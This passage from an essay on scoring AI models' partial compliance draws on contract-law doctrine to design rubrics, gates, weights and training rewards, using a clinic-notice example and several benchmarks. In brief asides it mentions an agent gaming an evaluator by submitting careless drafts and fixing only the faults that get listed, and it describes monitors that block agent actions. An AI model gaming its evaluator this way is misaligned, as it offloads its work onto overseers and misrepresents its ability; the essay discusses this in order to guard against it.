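The notice in Output D sounds like a tax demand. Suppose the manager would need 15 minutes to rewrite the Spanish. If she leaves it, she expects two worried patients to phone for three minutes each, so *u* is 6. She would also give up four minutes of her time to have the friendly tone she asked for, even if no patient noticed the difference, so *t* is 4. The deduction is the total of 10 minutes, because that is less than the 15 minutes a rewrite would take. If a perfect notice would have saved her 40 minutes of writing,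 the deduction is a quarter of the benefit. The satisfaction rate would take off only an eighth, because tone is one of eight terms.

By contrast, she can paste in the missing slogan within 30 seconds, so the deduction is half a minute, however much she likes the slogan.

The allowance for taste is the hardest number to estimate. A user who pays nothing for her answer may claim that every preference is worth an hour. The formula caps the allowance at the time the repair would take, but a grader can also look at what users do. If most of them send out stiffly worded notices unchanged, they probably don't mind the tone much. The judge in *Ruxley* drew on similar evidence, as he was not satisfied that Forsyth intended to build a new pool at that price. Sending a notice unchanged isn't conclusive evidence, because a user in a hurry may leave in a fault that annoys her.

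The repair time should cover only the user's own editing. If the model fixes the tone when she asks, the grader should record that as a separate achievement.

### A corrected failure is still a failure

American courts were slow to accept a right to correct, or "cure," defective work. Lawrence (1986) explains in *Cure After Breach of Contract Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts* that the traditional rule let the injured party cancel as soon as the other side committed a material breach, which left no time for a second try. As late as 1962, the law professor William Hawkland wrote that cure "has never caught on" as a way to deal with defective deliveries.

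The Uniform Commercial Code changed this for goods. Public.Law's *Cure by Seller of Improper Tender or Delivery* reproduces New York's version of section 2-508. If the buyer rejects the goods before the delivery date has passed, the seller can promptly say it will correct the problem and then deliver conforming goods by that date. If the date has passed, the seller gets a further reasonable time only if it had reasonable grounds to believe the buyer would accept the first delivery.

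The *Restatement* extended cure to contracts in general. Under section 242, the time allowed for cure depends partly on whether waiting would make it harder for the injured party to find a substitute. The manager can wait for a second draft if the notice goes out next week, but she may have to write it herself if the printer closes in ten minutes.

A replacement has to pass the same tests as the original. Lawrence notes that a buyer can also reject the second delivery if it fails to conform in any respect other than its date. The clinic's grader should likewise recheck all eight terms, because a model told to cut eight words may cut the phone number.

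The requirement of reasonable grounds is also useful because, without it, an agent could hand in a careless draft, wait for the evaluator to list the faults, and fix only those. The evaluator would then have done much of the agent's work. An evaluator can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or by telling the agent only that the draft failed.

According to Lawrence, cure reduces the damages and stops the injured party from cancelling, but the party at fault remains liable for the original breach. In the *Restatement*'s example of the 300 crates of onions, the seller could later cure its failure to ship them all, but the buyer could still claim for the delay if the failure was unjustified (Open Casebook).

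An evaluator should therefore report a first-attempt score and a final score. Suppose two models each write 100 notices, and the evaluator points out any failure and allows one correction:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable at the first attempt | 60 | 85 |
| Acceptable after one correction | 90 | 90 |
| Acceptable if users notice only half the failures | 75 | 87.5 |

The final scores are equal only because the evaluator caught every failure. Model X needed 40 complaints to reach 90, and Model Y needed 15. In the last row, users notice 20 of Model X's 40 failures, and the model corrects 15 of those 20. Final scores alone would not show how much Model X depends on users noticing its failures.

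### Recovery windows and blocked calls

Some frameworks for agents set a time limit on corrections. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tolerates a violation of a soft constraint if the agent recovers. The developer chooses a tolerance, δ, and a window of *k* steps. If the share of soft constraints that the agent satisfies falls below 1 − δ, the agent must bring it back to at least that level within *k* steps. The probability that the agent meets this requirement throughout a session must be at least *p*.

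Suppose there are ten soft constraints, δ is 0.1 and *k* is 3. The agent can break one constraint for the entire session without triggering the rule, because 90 per cent compliance is enough. If it breaks two at once, it has three more turns to bring the number down to one. It can't make corrections after the session ends, so an agent that breaks two constraints on its last turn has failed, whereas a seller can sometimes still correct a defective delivery after the delivery date.

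The window also doesn't limit repeated lapses. An agent could break two constraints, recover on the next turn, and repeat this all day without failing the requirement. Bhardwaj and colleagues partly compensate with a separate reliability index, one component of which falls as violations accumulate. A user who has to watch the agent all day would want to know both numbers.

In 1,980 sessions with seven models, an earlier version of their framework detected an average of between 5.2 and 6.8 soft violations per session. The most capable (frontier) models recovered every time, while success rates across all seven models ranged from 17 to 100 per cent. A report that gave only the recovery rate would make the frontier models look flawless, even though sessions typically contained several violations.

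In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez treat the gap in compliance between "block and warn" and the less forgiving "soft block" as a measure of how much of its failure an agent can correct if given the chance. Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.891 under "block and warn" and 0.724 under "soft block", so it benefited a good deal from further chances. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 0.896 and 0.937 respectively, so it did not benefit from them.

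"Block and warn" improved procedure but raised the accuracy of final answers by an average of only about two percentage points. A grader who gives credit for a correction should therefore check whether it improved the result or only the procedure.

A blocked call differs from a cured breach in that the system stops the call before it has any effect, so the customer never receives the defective performance. It is more like a seller finding a faulty machine in its own warehouse. The block is a point in favour of the whole system, but an evaluator who wants to know how the model would behave without the safeguard should still count the attempt.

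### Actions that cannot be undone

If Output C has already gone to the clinic's patients, the model can't cure it. It can write a version without the patient's name, but people who have read the first notice still know the name. Apologising and asking recipients to delete the notice may limit the harm, but neither meets the specification, which required that nobody learn the name from the notice.

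A payment to the wrong account is slightly different, because the bank or the recipient may return the money. But the agent can't recover it by redoing the task. It has to ask someone else for help, and the recipient may already have spent it. A grader should treat a successful recovery as a reduction in the loss and leave the original failure on the record.

For actions like these, a check is useful only if it happens before the action. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish a denial before an action, which stops it, from a denial afterwards, which only withholds the result. If a system "blocks" an email after the email tool has run, the agent may not see the confirmation, but the email has been sent. They warn that a product may advertise enforcement while offering only denial after the action.

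*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives an example of the first kind. An agent tries to refund $127 for an order. A monitor, a program that checks each step against the record so far, finds that the customer hasn't sent the item back and blocks the refund. The agent then asks for confirmation of the return. No money has left the account, so nobody has to recover it.

Evaluators can easily miss the difference between the two kinds of failure, because most tests run in simulated environments they can reset. Elkoussy and Perez tested enforcement only in settings where nothing needed to be rolled back. In a simulation, an agent that sends $127 to the wrong person and then sends it to the right one appears to have corrected itself. The evaluator should label payments, messages to outsiders and permanent deletions in advance, and should not raise the score for those terms because of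 any later step.

### When part of the work is worth keeping

Section 240 of the *Restatement* sometimes lets a party who has done only part of the job collect the price of that part. A court must be able to match the part with a share of the price, and the part must be worth roughly that share to the other side. The motel signs that worked individually met this test, but those that formed a series did not.

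Open Casebook prints another illustration that is closer to an agent's work. A man agrees to drive 10,000 logs down a river for one cent per log per mile. He brings 5,763 of them an average of 100 miles to the buyer's boom, the floating barrier that collects them, and leaves the other 4,237 part of the way down. The buyer can sell the delivered logs at the usual price, so the man earns $5,763. He earns nothing for moving the others, although he may have worked just as hard on them.

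A builder who walks out partway through a house fares worse. Even if the contract provides for monthly progress payments, he can't collect the payment for his last month of work under the contract. The payments are tied to his progress, but a month's work on an unfinished house isn't by itself worth the monthly payment to the owner.

Rubrics for long tasks often give credit for steps that deliver nothing on their own, a mistake this rule avoids. Suppose an agent must find an invoice, read the amount, enter it in the accounts and save the entry. A rubric with one point for each step gives three points out of four to an agent that never saves, even though the accounts are unchanged and the customer has received nothing. Points for each step can help a developer find where agents get stuck, but they don't measure what the customer received.

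An agent that completes half of a task can leave the user worse off than if it had never started. Suppose the clinic has 600 future appointments and asks one agent to write a reminder for each patient. If the agent stops after 300, the clinic can send those and write the rest later. A second agent has to move the appointments from the old calendar to a new one, deleting each old entry as it goes, and also stops after 300. Now neither calendar is complete, and a receptionist who checks only one could book two patients into the same slot.

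A grader can test for this by comparing the unfinished result with the situation before the agent started, assuming no more work will be done. How easily someone else could finish also matters. In one of the *Restatement*'s illustrations, a contractor grades the land for a housing development and then refuses to build the streets. He can still collect the $75,000 agreed for the grading, partly because the owner can easily hire another firm for the streets. If the second agent had left a list of the appointments it had moved, the receptionist could have finished the job in an afternoon.

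Sales law leaves more of the choice to the buyer, who may accept some commercial units and reject the rest under section 2-601 of the Uniform Commercial Code. A commercial unit is something the trade treats as a whole, such as a machine or a suite of furniture, so the buyer can't keep one chair from a suite and return the rest. Similarly, a user can keep three sections of a report and discard the fourth if the three don't rely on it. The grader should divide the output where a user could sensibly divide it, even if the rubric divides it elsewhere.

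A party whose failure is material, and whose work doesn't divide into separately priced parts, may still have a claim in *restitution*, which is payment for a benefit the other side received and kept. The *Restatement* limits this payment to the amount by which the benefit exceeds the loss caused by the breach, regardless of the effort spent. Suppose an agent abandons a report but leaves notes that would have taken the user 50 minutes to compile, and she spends 20 minutes working out which of them are reliable. The net benefit is 30 minutes. If sorting them out took 70 minutes, she would be 20 minutes worse off, and a score that can't fall below zero would not show that loss.

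Restitution doesn't turn a material breach into substantial performance. The builder who walks out has still broken the contract, even though the owner pays for the foundations. Likewise, the grader should say that the report failed and that about 30 minutes' worth of it was usable, rather than give it a middling score, which could also describe a complete report with a few mistakes.

### Small defects across thousands of outputs

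Many businesses use a model to produce the same kind of text thousands of times. Section 2-612 of the Uniform Commercial Code covers a similar arrangement, in which a seller delivers goods in instalments. A defective instalment counts as a breach of the whole contract only if it "substantially impairs" the value of the whole. The grader therefore has to judge individual outputs and then the batch.

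Suppose a company that runs clinics orders 10,000 notices, and 200 of them (2 per cent) lack a phone number. Each defective notice takes 30 seconds to repair, so the repairs should take less than two hours. But nobody knows which notices are defective. If a person has to read all of them at 20 seconds each, finding the defects takes about 56 hours. A defect that is immaterial in any one notice could then substantially impair the value of the whole batch, because the company can't trust any notice it hasn't checked.

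The pattern of the defects can change how much the failure rate matters, so the grader should first ask whether the company can easily find the bad outputs. A program can search 10,000 notices for a missing phone number in seconds, which makes the batch almost as good as a perfect one, but it can't find 200 notices in which the model has subtly misdescribed the parking.

The average can also hide a total failure for one customer. If the 200 bad notices are spread evenly, each clinic has four, but if they all belong to one clinic that sends 200 notices, all its patients get a defective notice. That clinic's instalment is not acceptable, even though the batch as a whole may still be.

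Such clustering seems likely, because a model's failures depend heavily on the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave 6,000 retail and finance tasks to two copies of the same small model, with the first handing its work to the second. At least one copy failed on 2,418 tasks, and both failed on 2,177 of those, or 90 per cent. Some of the second copy's failures may have come from the first copy's bad work, but the overlap was still above 80 per cent when the copies could not see each other's work. All the tests used a setting that keeps a model's answers fairly consistent, which probably increased the overlap. Even so, a company that finds a bad notice should look next at other notices with similar inputs, and shouldn't expect a second copy of the same model to do much better on them.

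Some defects appear only when several actions are considered together. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of a $4,800 payment, which looks normal by itself. Five in a row to the same destination suggest that someone is splitting a large sum to avoid a reporting threshold. Barke and Murali describe less sinister cases, such as an agent that makes several reasonable purchases that together exceed the user's budget, or one that schedules overlapping meetings. A grader who checked each purchase separately would pass them all. The budget is a term of the whole task, so the grader has to keep a running total and check it against the budget after every purchase.

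A court also considers past instalments when judging the latest one, because earlier defaults under the same contract count towards materiality, as do defaults on other contracts. If the company has paid for 10,000 notices a month for a year, and the same fault returns each month after the supplier has promised to fix it, it has a better case for cancelling in the twelfth month than in the first. But if the twelfth batch is no worse than the others, an evaluator grading only that batch should give it the same score.

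## Combining the terms into one score

The clinic's grader has identified which terms each notice missed and which failures are material. Anyone comparing models across thousands of notices will also want one number for each notice, so the grader needs a rule for combining the terms, and four are common. In the formulas below, *c*₁ is 1 if the output meets term 1 and 0 otherwise, *w*₁ is the weight of term 1, and *n* is the number of terms.

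| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *cₙ* |
| Satisfaction rate | (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *cₙ*) / *n* |
| Weighted sum | (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *wₙcₙ*) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *wₙ*) |
| Weighted sum with a gate | 0 if a condition fails or a failure is material; otherwise the weighted sum |

Suppose the manager, before seeing any draft, gives terms 1 to 8 the weights 5, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 20. The address and date have the most weight, and the slogan, tone and headings have the least.

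| Output | All-or-nothing | Satisfaction rate | Weighted sum | With a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 208 words | 0 | 0.875 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B: opening date a week late | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0 |
| C: names a patient | 0 | 0.875 | 0.85 | 0 |
| D: no slogan, unfriendly tone, plain headings | 0 | 0.625 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Only the gated score ranks the two usable notices, A and D, above the two that the grader rejected. The satisfaction rate ranks D last, although patients could use that notice to find the clinic.

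### All-or-nothing and the satisfaction rate

All-or-nothing scoring makes sense when a partly correct output is worthless, like the invoice record with a missing bracket. The result also doesn't depend on how the rubric's author divides the request into terms. If the manager splits term 1 into an address term and a date term, a notice still has to get both right to pass. Under the satisfaction rate, the same split raises Output B's score from 7/8 to 8/9, although its date is still wrong.

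All-or-nothing scoring discards nearly all the information about which terms an output met. Eight terms can be met or missed in 256 combinations, and 255 of them score 0. The satisfaction rate has only nine possible values for these combinations, so very different outputs often tie, as A, B and C do. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls these two problems sparsity and ambiguity, and discusses them as obstacles to training.

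*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The paper reports both prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts for which a model follows every instruction, and instruction-level accuracy, the share of all instructions that it follows. GPT-4 scored 76.89 per cent on the first and 83.57 per cent on the second. A smaller model, PaLM 2 S, scored 43.07 and 55.76 per cent.

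IFEval also has a "loose" version of each measure, which removes formatting marks, the first line or the last line and checks again, so that an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" doesn't cause a failure. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, it can also excuse a real failure, because deleting a line shortens the text. Output A would pass the loose test if its first line had eight or more words.

*Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred language models, still reports both measures but adds a gate for instructions that users rarely write down. A response scores zero if it is in the wrong language, incoherent or excessively repetitive, however many explicit instructions it follows.

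### Why a plain sum is too forgiving

*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, uses a weighted sum. Annotators give each criterion a weight, a judge marks it pass or fail, and the agent's score on a task is the weight of the criteria it passed divided by the total weight. The benchmark then averages the task scores equally, regardless of how many criteria each task has.

A weighted sum resembles the contract price less damages, because every failure reduces the score and important failures reduce it more. But successes on minor terms can make up for an essential failure. A fifth notice might be in Spanish and have the right address and date, but leave out the phone number and slogan, run to 230 words and sound unfriendly. It would score 13 out of 20, or 0.65. Output B scores higher, at 0.75, although it would keep patients away for the clinic's first week.

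The manager could correct the ranking with larger weights. Each of terms 1 to 3 would have to weigh more than all the ordinary terms combined, which total 8, so that every notice that fails one of the three ranks below every notice that meets them all. If she raises all three weights to 9, Output B falls below even the fifth notice, but it still scores 26 out of 35, or 0.74, which looks respectable. She would also have to recheck the weights whenever she added an ordinary term.

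Equal weights make the problem worse. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about the capital of France. The answer that names the wrong city scores higher because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that a weighted sum can penalise an essential failure very little. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them that way. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

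Under contract law, good work elsewhere doesn't make up for a material breach. Bolton's heating system left the house cold, and he could not have earned its price by fitting better-looking radiators. A gated score applies the same rule. Any output with a material failure gets zero, however good the rest is, and the weighted sum sets deductions only for outputs that pass.

For essential terms, the gate should close only if the grader finds the failure material. If it closed automatically on any failure, it would turn those terms into conditions.

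Another reason to have few gates is that wrongly failing a single gated term gives a good output a score of zero. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 2 per cent of the gated terms that an output meets, and that these mistakes are independent. With three gated terms, about 6 per cent of good outputs would score zero, and with ten, about 18 per cent would.

### Gates in published rubrics

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a gate to train models that answer questions about images. They object that a plain weighted sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory". Their rubrics label each criterion essential or additional and score it from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 is a failure, and a score from 0.5 up to but not including 1 means that the output partly meets the criterion. Their gate, which they call a mask, sets the reward to zero in either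 of two cases:

- the output fails at least one essential criterion
- the output only partly meets at least two essential criteria

Otherwise, the output keeps its weighted sum. A second mask gives zero to outputs that get stuck in a loop or mix languages.

The rule about two partly met criteria accounts for defects that add up, as they did in Bolton's heating system, but it counts them whether or not they make each other worse. Suppose a notice says "40 Mill Rd" and leaves the English word "parking" in a Spanish sentence, and the judge gives half credit for each term. The notice would pass the mask with either slip alone, but with both it scores zero, even though patients could still read it and find the clinic.

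The mask can also pass an output that should fail. Output B has the right address, so a judge might decide that it partly meets term 1. B would then pass the mask and, with half credit for that term, score 0.875. The manager can prevent this by making the address and the date separate essential terms.

Yu and colleagues stretch the scores on each criterion across a group of outputs for the same request, then apply the mask. If the lowest and highest scores in a group are 0.92 and 0.99, both above the pass threshold, they become 0.5 and 1. Stretching makes similar outputs easier to tell apart in training. An evaluator shouldn't copy it, because an output that scored 0.92 on two essential criteria could get zero if others in the group scored slightly higher.

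*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long web-search tasks, arranges each task's criteria in a tree, with an average of 50 nodes per tree. Each node is critical or non-critical. If any critical node scores below 1, the node above it scores 0. If all the critical nodes score 1, the node above them gets the average of the non-critical nodes below it, so an agent earns no partial credit just for meeting the basic requirements. A node with only critical nodes below it scores 1 or 0.

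This arrangement can limit a gate's effect to one part of the task. In one example, an agent has to find five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is critical to the whole task, so exceeding it reduces the total score to zero. A wardrobe that fails one of its own requirements scores zero, but the other four pieces keep their credit. The result resembles payment for separate parts under section 240 of the *Restatement*. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, uses the same formula.

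Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, object that this rule often gives nothing for real progress. Their benchmark asks agents to edit PowerPoint slides. In one task, the agent had to add a fourth processor to a diagram. It drew the circle, but put it in the wrong place and didn't update the rest of the slide. The rule in *Mind2Web 2* would have given it zero. Gandhi and colleagues use this formula instead:

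score = max{0, average of critical criteria − 0.3 × (1 − average of non-critical criteria)}

Failures on non-critical criteria can therefore lower the score by at most 0.3, and an agent that completes half of the critical work can earn up to half marks.

One test of the rubrics used slides that annotators produced at four levels of completion for 30 tasks. The rubric scores and the intended levels had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Scores fell in the right band for every attempt with no progress, 44.44 per cent of those with "some progress", 61.54 per cent of those with "significant progress" and 88.89 per cent of the perfect ones. Agreement was therefore weakest in the middle of the scale, where partial credit matters most.

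The objection is good if the aim is to measure how far an agent got, because a developer needs to know that an agent can draw the circle. But the notice in Output C meets two of the three critical terms and every noncritical term, so the formula would give it 0.67, even though the manager must not send it. Gates are better for deciding whether somebody can use the output. Evidence of progress, like restitution for unfinished work, belongs in a separate figure.

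In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) reserve the veto for things a model must avoid. Their rubrics for questions about images label each criterion as essential, important, optional or "pitfall". Meeting the first three types adds to a weighted sum, while committing a pitfall error cancels the credit. For the clinic, this would give zero to Output C, which did something forbidden, but not to Output B, which got something essential wrong. This matches the distinction between a condition and an essential term, but the formula has no second stage that could reject B for a material failure.

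The table applies these designs to the clinic's notices, assuming that the judge fails Output B on term 1. Terms 1 to 3 count as critical or essential, except that term 2 is the pitfall in the last row. The first and last rows use the manager's weights, and the other two average the terms equally, as their formulas require. The last row omits the separate reward that Tian and colleagues give for a correct final answer.

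| Design | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| *Mind2Web 2* | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Tian and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.82 |

All four rank Output A first, but Output D's score ranges from 0.40 to 0.85. A reader who sees only a score of 0.40 can't tell whether the notice is unusable or merely plain.

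*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead proposes grouping the criteria. An output earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the same editing test, grouping reduced the gain for naming an item from 7.3 points to 2.2 and raised the penalty for deleting the key recommendation from 0.9 points to 2.2.

High scores in some groups can still offset a low score in another, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose the manager puts the terms for the address and date, Spanish, and the phone number in one group, the ban on naming patients in a second, and everything else in a third. A and D each lose the third group's points and score 0.75. B loses the first group's points and scores 0.40. C loses only the 3 points for the ban on naming patients, so it ranks first with 0.85. Grouping makes minor successes count for less,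 but a term that protects outsiders still needs its own gate.

### Credit for near misses

All these rules start from a judgment on each term, which is often a plain pass or fail. Output A gets the same 0 for length as a notice of 2,000 words would. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeIF*, give partial credit for terms that a program can measure, using the formula

credit = *e*^(−α*v*)

Here *v* is the size of the miss divided by the scale of the limit, and α, which is set to 3, controls how quickly credit falls. For a limit with a maximum, the scale is the midpoint of the permitted range. "At most 200 words" allows anything from 0 to 200, so the scale is 100. Output A is 8 words over the limit, so *v* is 8/100, or 0.08, and the credit is *e*^(−3 × 0.08), or about 0.79.

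If the grader uses 0.79 instead of 0 for term 5, Output A's weighted score rises from 0.90 to 0.98, which better fits the earlier conclusion that eight extra words did the manager almost no harm. The result depends on the assumed α. Credit for the same overrun would be 0.92 if α were 1 and 0.45 if it were 10.

The choice of scale also affects the credit. If the manager had asked for exactly 200 words, the scale would be 200 and a notice of 208 words would get 0.89. A notice of 192 words would get the same credit if she had asked for at least 200. So going eight words over a maximum loses nearly twice as much credit as falling eight words short of a minimum, although nothing suggests that users mind it more.

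When a term applies to several parts of an output, such as a word limit on every paragraph, Wen and colleagues take the geometric mean of the parts' credits. One low credit lowers this mean more than it would lower an ordinary average. If three paragraphs meet a 50-word limit and a fourth has 60 words, the fourth gets a credit of 0.30. The geometric mean is 0.74, and the ordinary average is 0.83.

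The score is the number of terms an output fully meets, plus the average credit for the terms it fails, divided by the total number of terms. Near misses together can never count for more than one fully met term, so a model can't get a better score by almost meeting every term. Output A scores 7.79/8, or 0.97.

B and C would each get 0.88 because the formula treats a yes-or-no term as a target of 1 and scores a complete failure at *e*^(−3), or about 0.05. Partial credit therefore doesn't replace a gate.

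The formula measures how far an output missed a limit, which doesn't always reflect the harm. An opening date that is wrong by only one day could still send patients to the wrong building. For the text-message system with a 200-word limit, 201 words is as useless as 300. Graders should use the formula only for ordinary terms where a bigger miss does more harm.

### Terms that overlap or depend on each other

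A rubric can count one defect several times. Suppose its author replaces "keep the tone friendly" with separate terms for a warm greeting, a friendly tone and a kind closing. Although neither notice has changed, Output D now meets five terms out of ten, so its satisfaction rate falls from 0.625 to 0.50. Output B's rate rises from 0.875 to 0.90.

Overlap also inflates the credit for a success. In another case from Yang, Pan and colleagues, the less informative of two answers about longer opening hours scores higher because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. A grader shouldn't give or take points three times for the same sentence, just as a court wouldn't award damages three times for the same loss.

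*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests testing for redundancy by removing a criterion and checking whether the rubric still evaluates the same things. If only the distribution of points changes, the criterion is redundant. Criteria aren't redundant just because one depends on another. A data record has to be in a valid format before a program can look for its required fields, but the format and the fields are separate requirements.

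Correlated scores can also be a sign that criteria overlap. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on five rubric criteria had correlations between 0.45 and 0.74 across 210 attempts. The paper concludes that the five criteria probably measure two or three underlying qualities, yet each criterion helped to explain which work was acceptable. Scores on two criteria can rise and fall together because good agents tend to meet both, so a high correlation is a reason to reread the criteria but not to delete one.

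Dependent terms need a different rule. *Mind2Web 2* gives the example of finding a particular paper and then its first author's email address. If the agent finds the wrong paper, the benchmark doesn't evaluate the address. That seems right, because an accurate address for the wrong person is no use. The agent should lose credit for both items, because its one mistake left both undelivered.

Sometimes failing one term leaves nothing for another to apply to. If a notice has no headings, the grader has to decide whether it also fails the term about putting them in bold. The manager asked for bold headings, so she hasn't got what she wanted. If she had written "put any headings in bold", a notice without headings would comply with that term.

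### Who should set the weights

The user knows best how much each term matters, but few users will assign eight weights before asking for a notice. *LifeSearch* relies on annotators, and Tian and colleagues have a language model write both the criteria and the weights. For a benchmark, the best people to set the weights are probably those who do the kind of work it tests. Whoever sets the weights should do so before seeing the outputs, for the same reason that the grader sorts the terms first.

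Yang, Pan and colleagues doubt that language models can reliably assign weights to a whole list of criteria at once. Their method asks a model which criterion in each pair matters more, showing every pair in both orders. If the two answers disagree, the method treats the criteria as equal. It converts each preference into a fixed ratio, then calculates the weights in a standard way, as the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios. If too many comparisons contradict each other, the model has to redo them.

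Suppose the ratio is 2, and the model ranks the opening date above the phone number and both above bold headings. The weights are then 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. With this ratio, no criterion can weigh more than four times as much as another, so the method can't make naming a patient outweigh everything else. It is for setting deductions among ordinary terms after the gates are in place.

On six benchmarks, these weights were more accurate than equal weights at predicting which of two answers was better. But *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent gain from changing how a rubric combines its criteria once the criteria were fixed. The two results are compatible because the 2026 comparison started with importance scores from 1 to 5, so it tested whether other weights improve on reasonable ones. Careful criteria and rough weights may be enough for most purposes.

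An evaluator should check whether changing the weights changes the ranking. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) gives an example in which two attributes have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and candidate A comes first. The order stays the same at 0.5 and 0.5 or at 0.7 and 0.3, but B overtakes A at 0.8 and 0.2. If tiny changes had reversed the order, readers would have reason to suspect that somebody had picked the weights to suit the result.

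Published rankings can be fairly stable when the scoring formula changes. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents that run online shops, gives 70 per cent of the weight to business results, 20 per cent to reliability and 10 per cent to continuity. When the researchers raised reliability to 40 per cent and lowered business results to 50 per cent, the top four models and the bottom one kept their places, but GPT-5.6 Sol moved just ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), the same four models stayed on top under every combination of measures tried.

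The clinic's weighted ranking is more fragile. If the manager raises the weight of a friendly tone from 1 to 4, Output D falls to 0.74 and Output B rises to 0.78, so the notice with the wrong date ranks above the unfriendly one. With a gate, B and C stay at zero whatever weights she chooses. She can still change the order of A and D, but both are good enough to send.

Fixed weights are also only estimates of how much a failure will matter. Output D loses 0.05 for its tone under these weights, but it lost a quarter under the earlier estimate in minutes. Estimating in minutes is better when an evaluator has time to examine each output, but fixed weights are easier to apply to 10,000 notices.

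### Reporting more than one number

Averages can hide frequent failures. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on 941 clinical tasks and reported five separate scores. Overall safety scores ranged from 77.5 to 97.1 out of 100, but on cancer-staging tasks the median model broke at least one safety requirement in 87.7 per cent of cases.

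The models also ranked differently on the separate scores, which one combined score would have hidden. In treatment tasks, GPT-5.1 outscored Baichuan-M2-32B on the quality of its decisions, 94.3 to 69.3, but scored lower on using the evidence in the patient's record, 82.6 to 90.6.

A grader should therefore publish three results beside any single number: whether the output met the conditions, which failures were material, and how much it lost for the rest. For the clinic's notices, using pass-or-fail credit, the results are:

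| Output | Conditions | Material failures | Deductions | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Met | None | 0.10 for length | 0.90 |
| B | Met | Wrong opening date | None | 0 |
| C | Failed: names a patient | Not weighed | None | 0 |
| D | Met | None | 0.15 for slogan, tone and headings | 0.85 |

The manager can see that B needs one correction and C needs a name removed, which two zeros would not tell her.

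The drawback is that models become harder to rank. Suppose Models P and Q each write 100 notices. Of P's notices, 2 fail a condition, 10 have a material failure, and the rest lose an average of 0.05. None of Q's notices fail a condition, but 15 have a material failure, and the rest lose an average of 0.02. The average gated scores are almost equal, at 0.836 for P and 0.833 for Q. No single ranking suits every clinic, because one that worries most about privacy would choose Q, while one that checks every notice for names might prefer P.

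The average deduction can also mislead because it covers only outputs that passed. A model that fails the difficult requests may appear to write cleaner notices than one that completes them with small faults. Comparing deductions only on requests that both models passed avoids this problem.

Results from different benchmarks are even harder to compare, because each benchmark has its own conditions. Within one benchmark, publishing the data helps. *StoreBench* publishes the average for each component, so anyone can recalculate its ranking with other weights. Averages aren't enough to recalculate a gated score, because the gate applies to each output before any averaging. Other people can test a different gate only if the evaluator publishes each output's result on every term.

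## Rewarding partial compliance during training

An evaluator can publish several results for each notice, but reinforcement learning needs a single reward. A developer might reuse the grader's score as that reward, but the score can work poorly for training even if it grades the output fairly.

Damages compensate for a past loss. Forsyth received £2,500 for his shallow swimming pool, regardless of how the award might affect the builder's later work. In training, the developer owes the model nothing for a notice it has written, so the reward matters only because it makes similar outputs more or less likely. The developer therefore has to predict what the model will write in future if this notice scores higher than the alternatives, which depends partly on what those alternatives are.

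### How rewards change a model

Developers usually train language models on rewards with *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the model's parameters in small steps to raise its average reward. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), each step works like this:

1. The model writes a group of outputs for the same request, often eight or more.
2. A judge or a program gives each output a reward.
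3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's *advantage*.
4. The software changes the parameters so that outputs with positive advantages become more likely and outputs with negative advantages become less likely.

If all the rewards in a request's group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request. For this reason, the multi-reward training method in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) skips any reward that doesn't vary within a group.

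Suppose the clinic's four notices form one group. Their advantages under the four scoring rules would be:

| Reward | A: 208 words | B: wrong date | C: names a patient | D: three minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Satisfaction rate | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Weighted sum | +1.15 | −1.61 | +0.23 | +0.23 |
| Weighted sum with a gate | +1.06 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +0.94 |

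The satisfaction rate would train the model to write more notices with wrong dates and patients' names. The weighted sum discourages wrong dates but still makes naming a patient slightly more likely. The 0.85 for Output C was too generous as a grade, and it does more harm as a reward because it is above this group's average.

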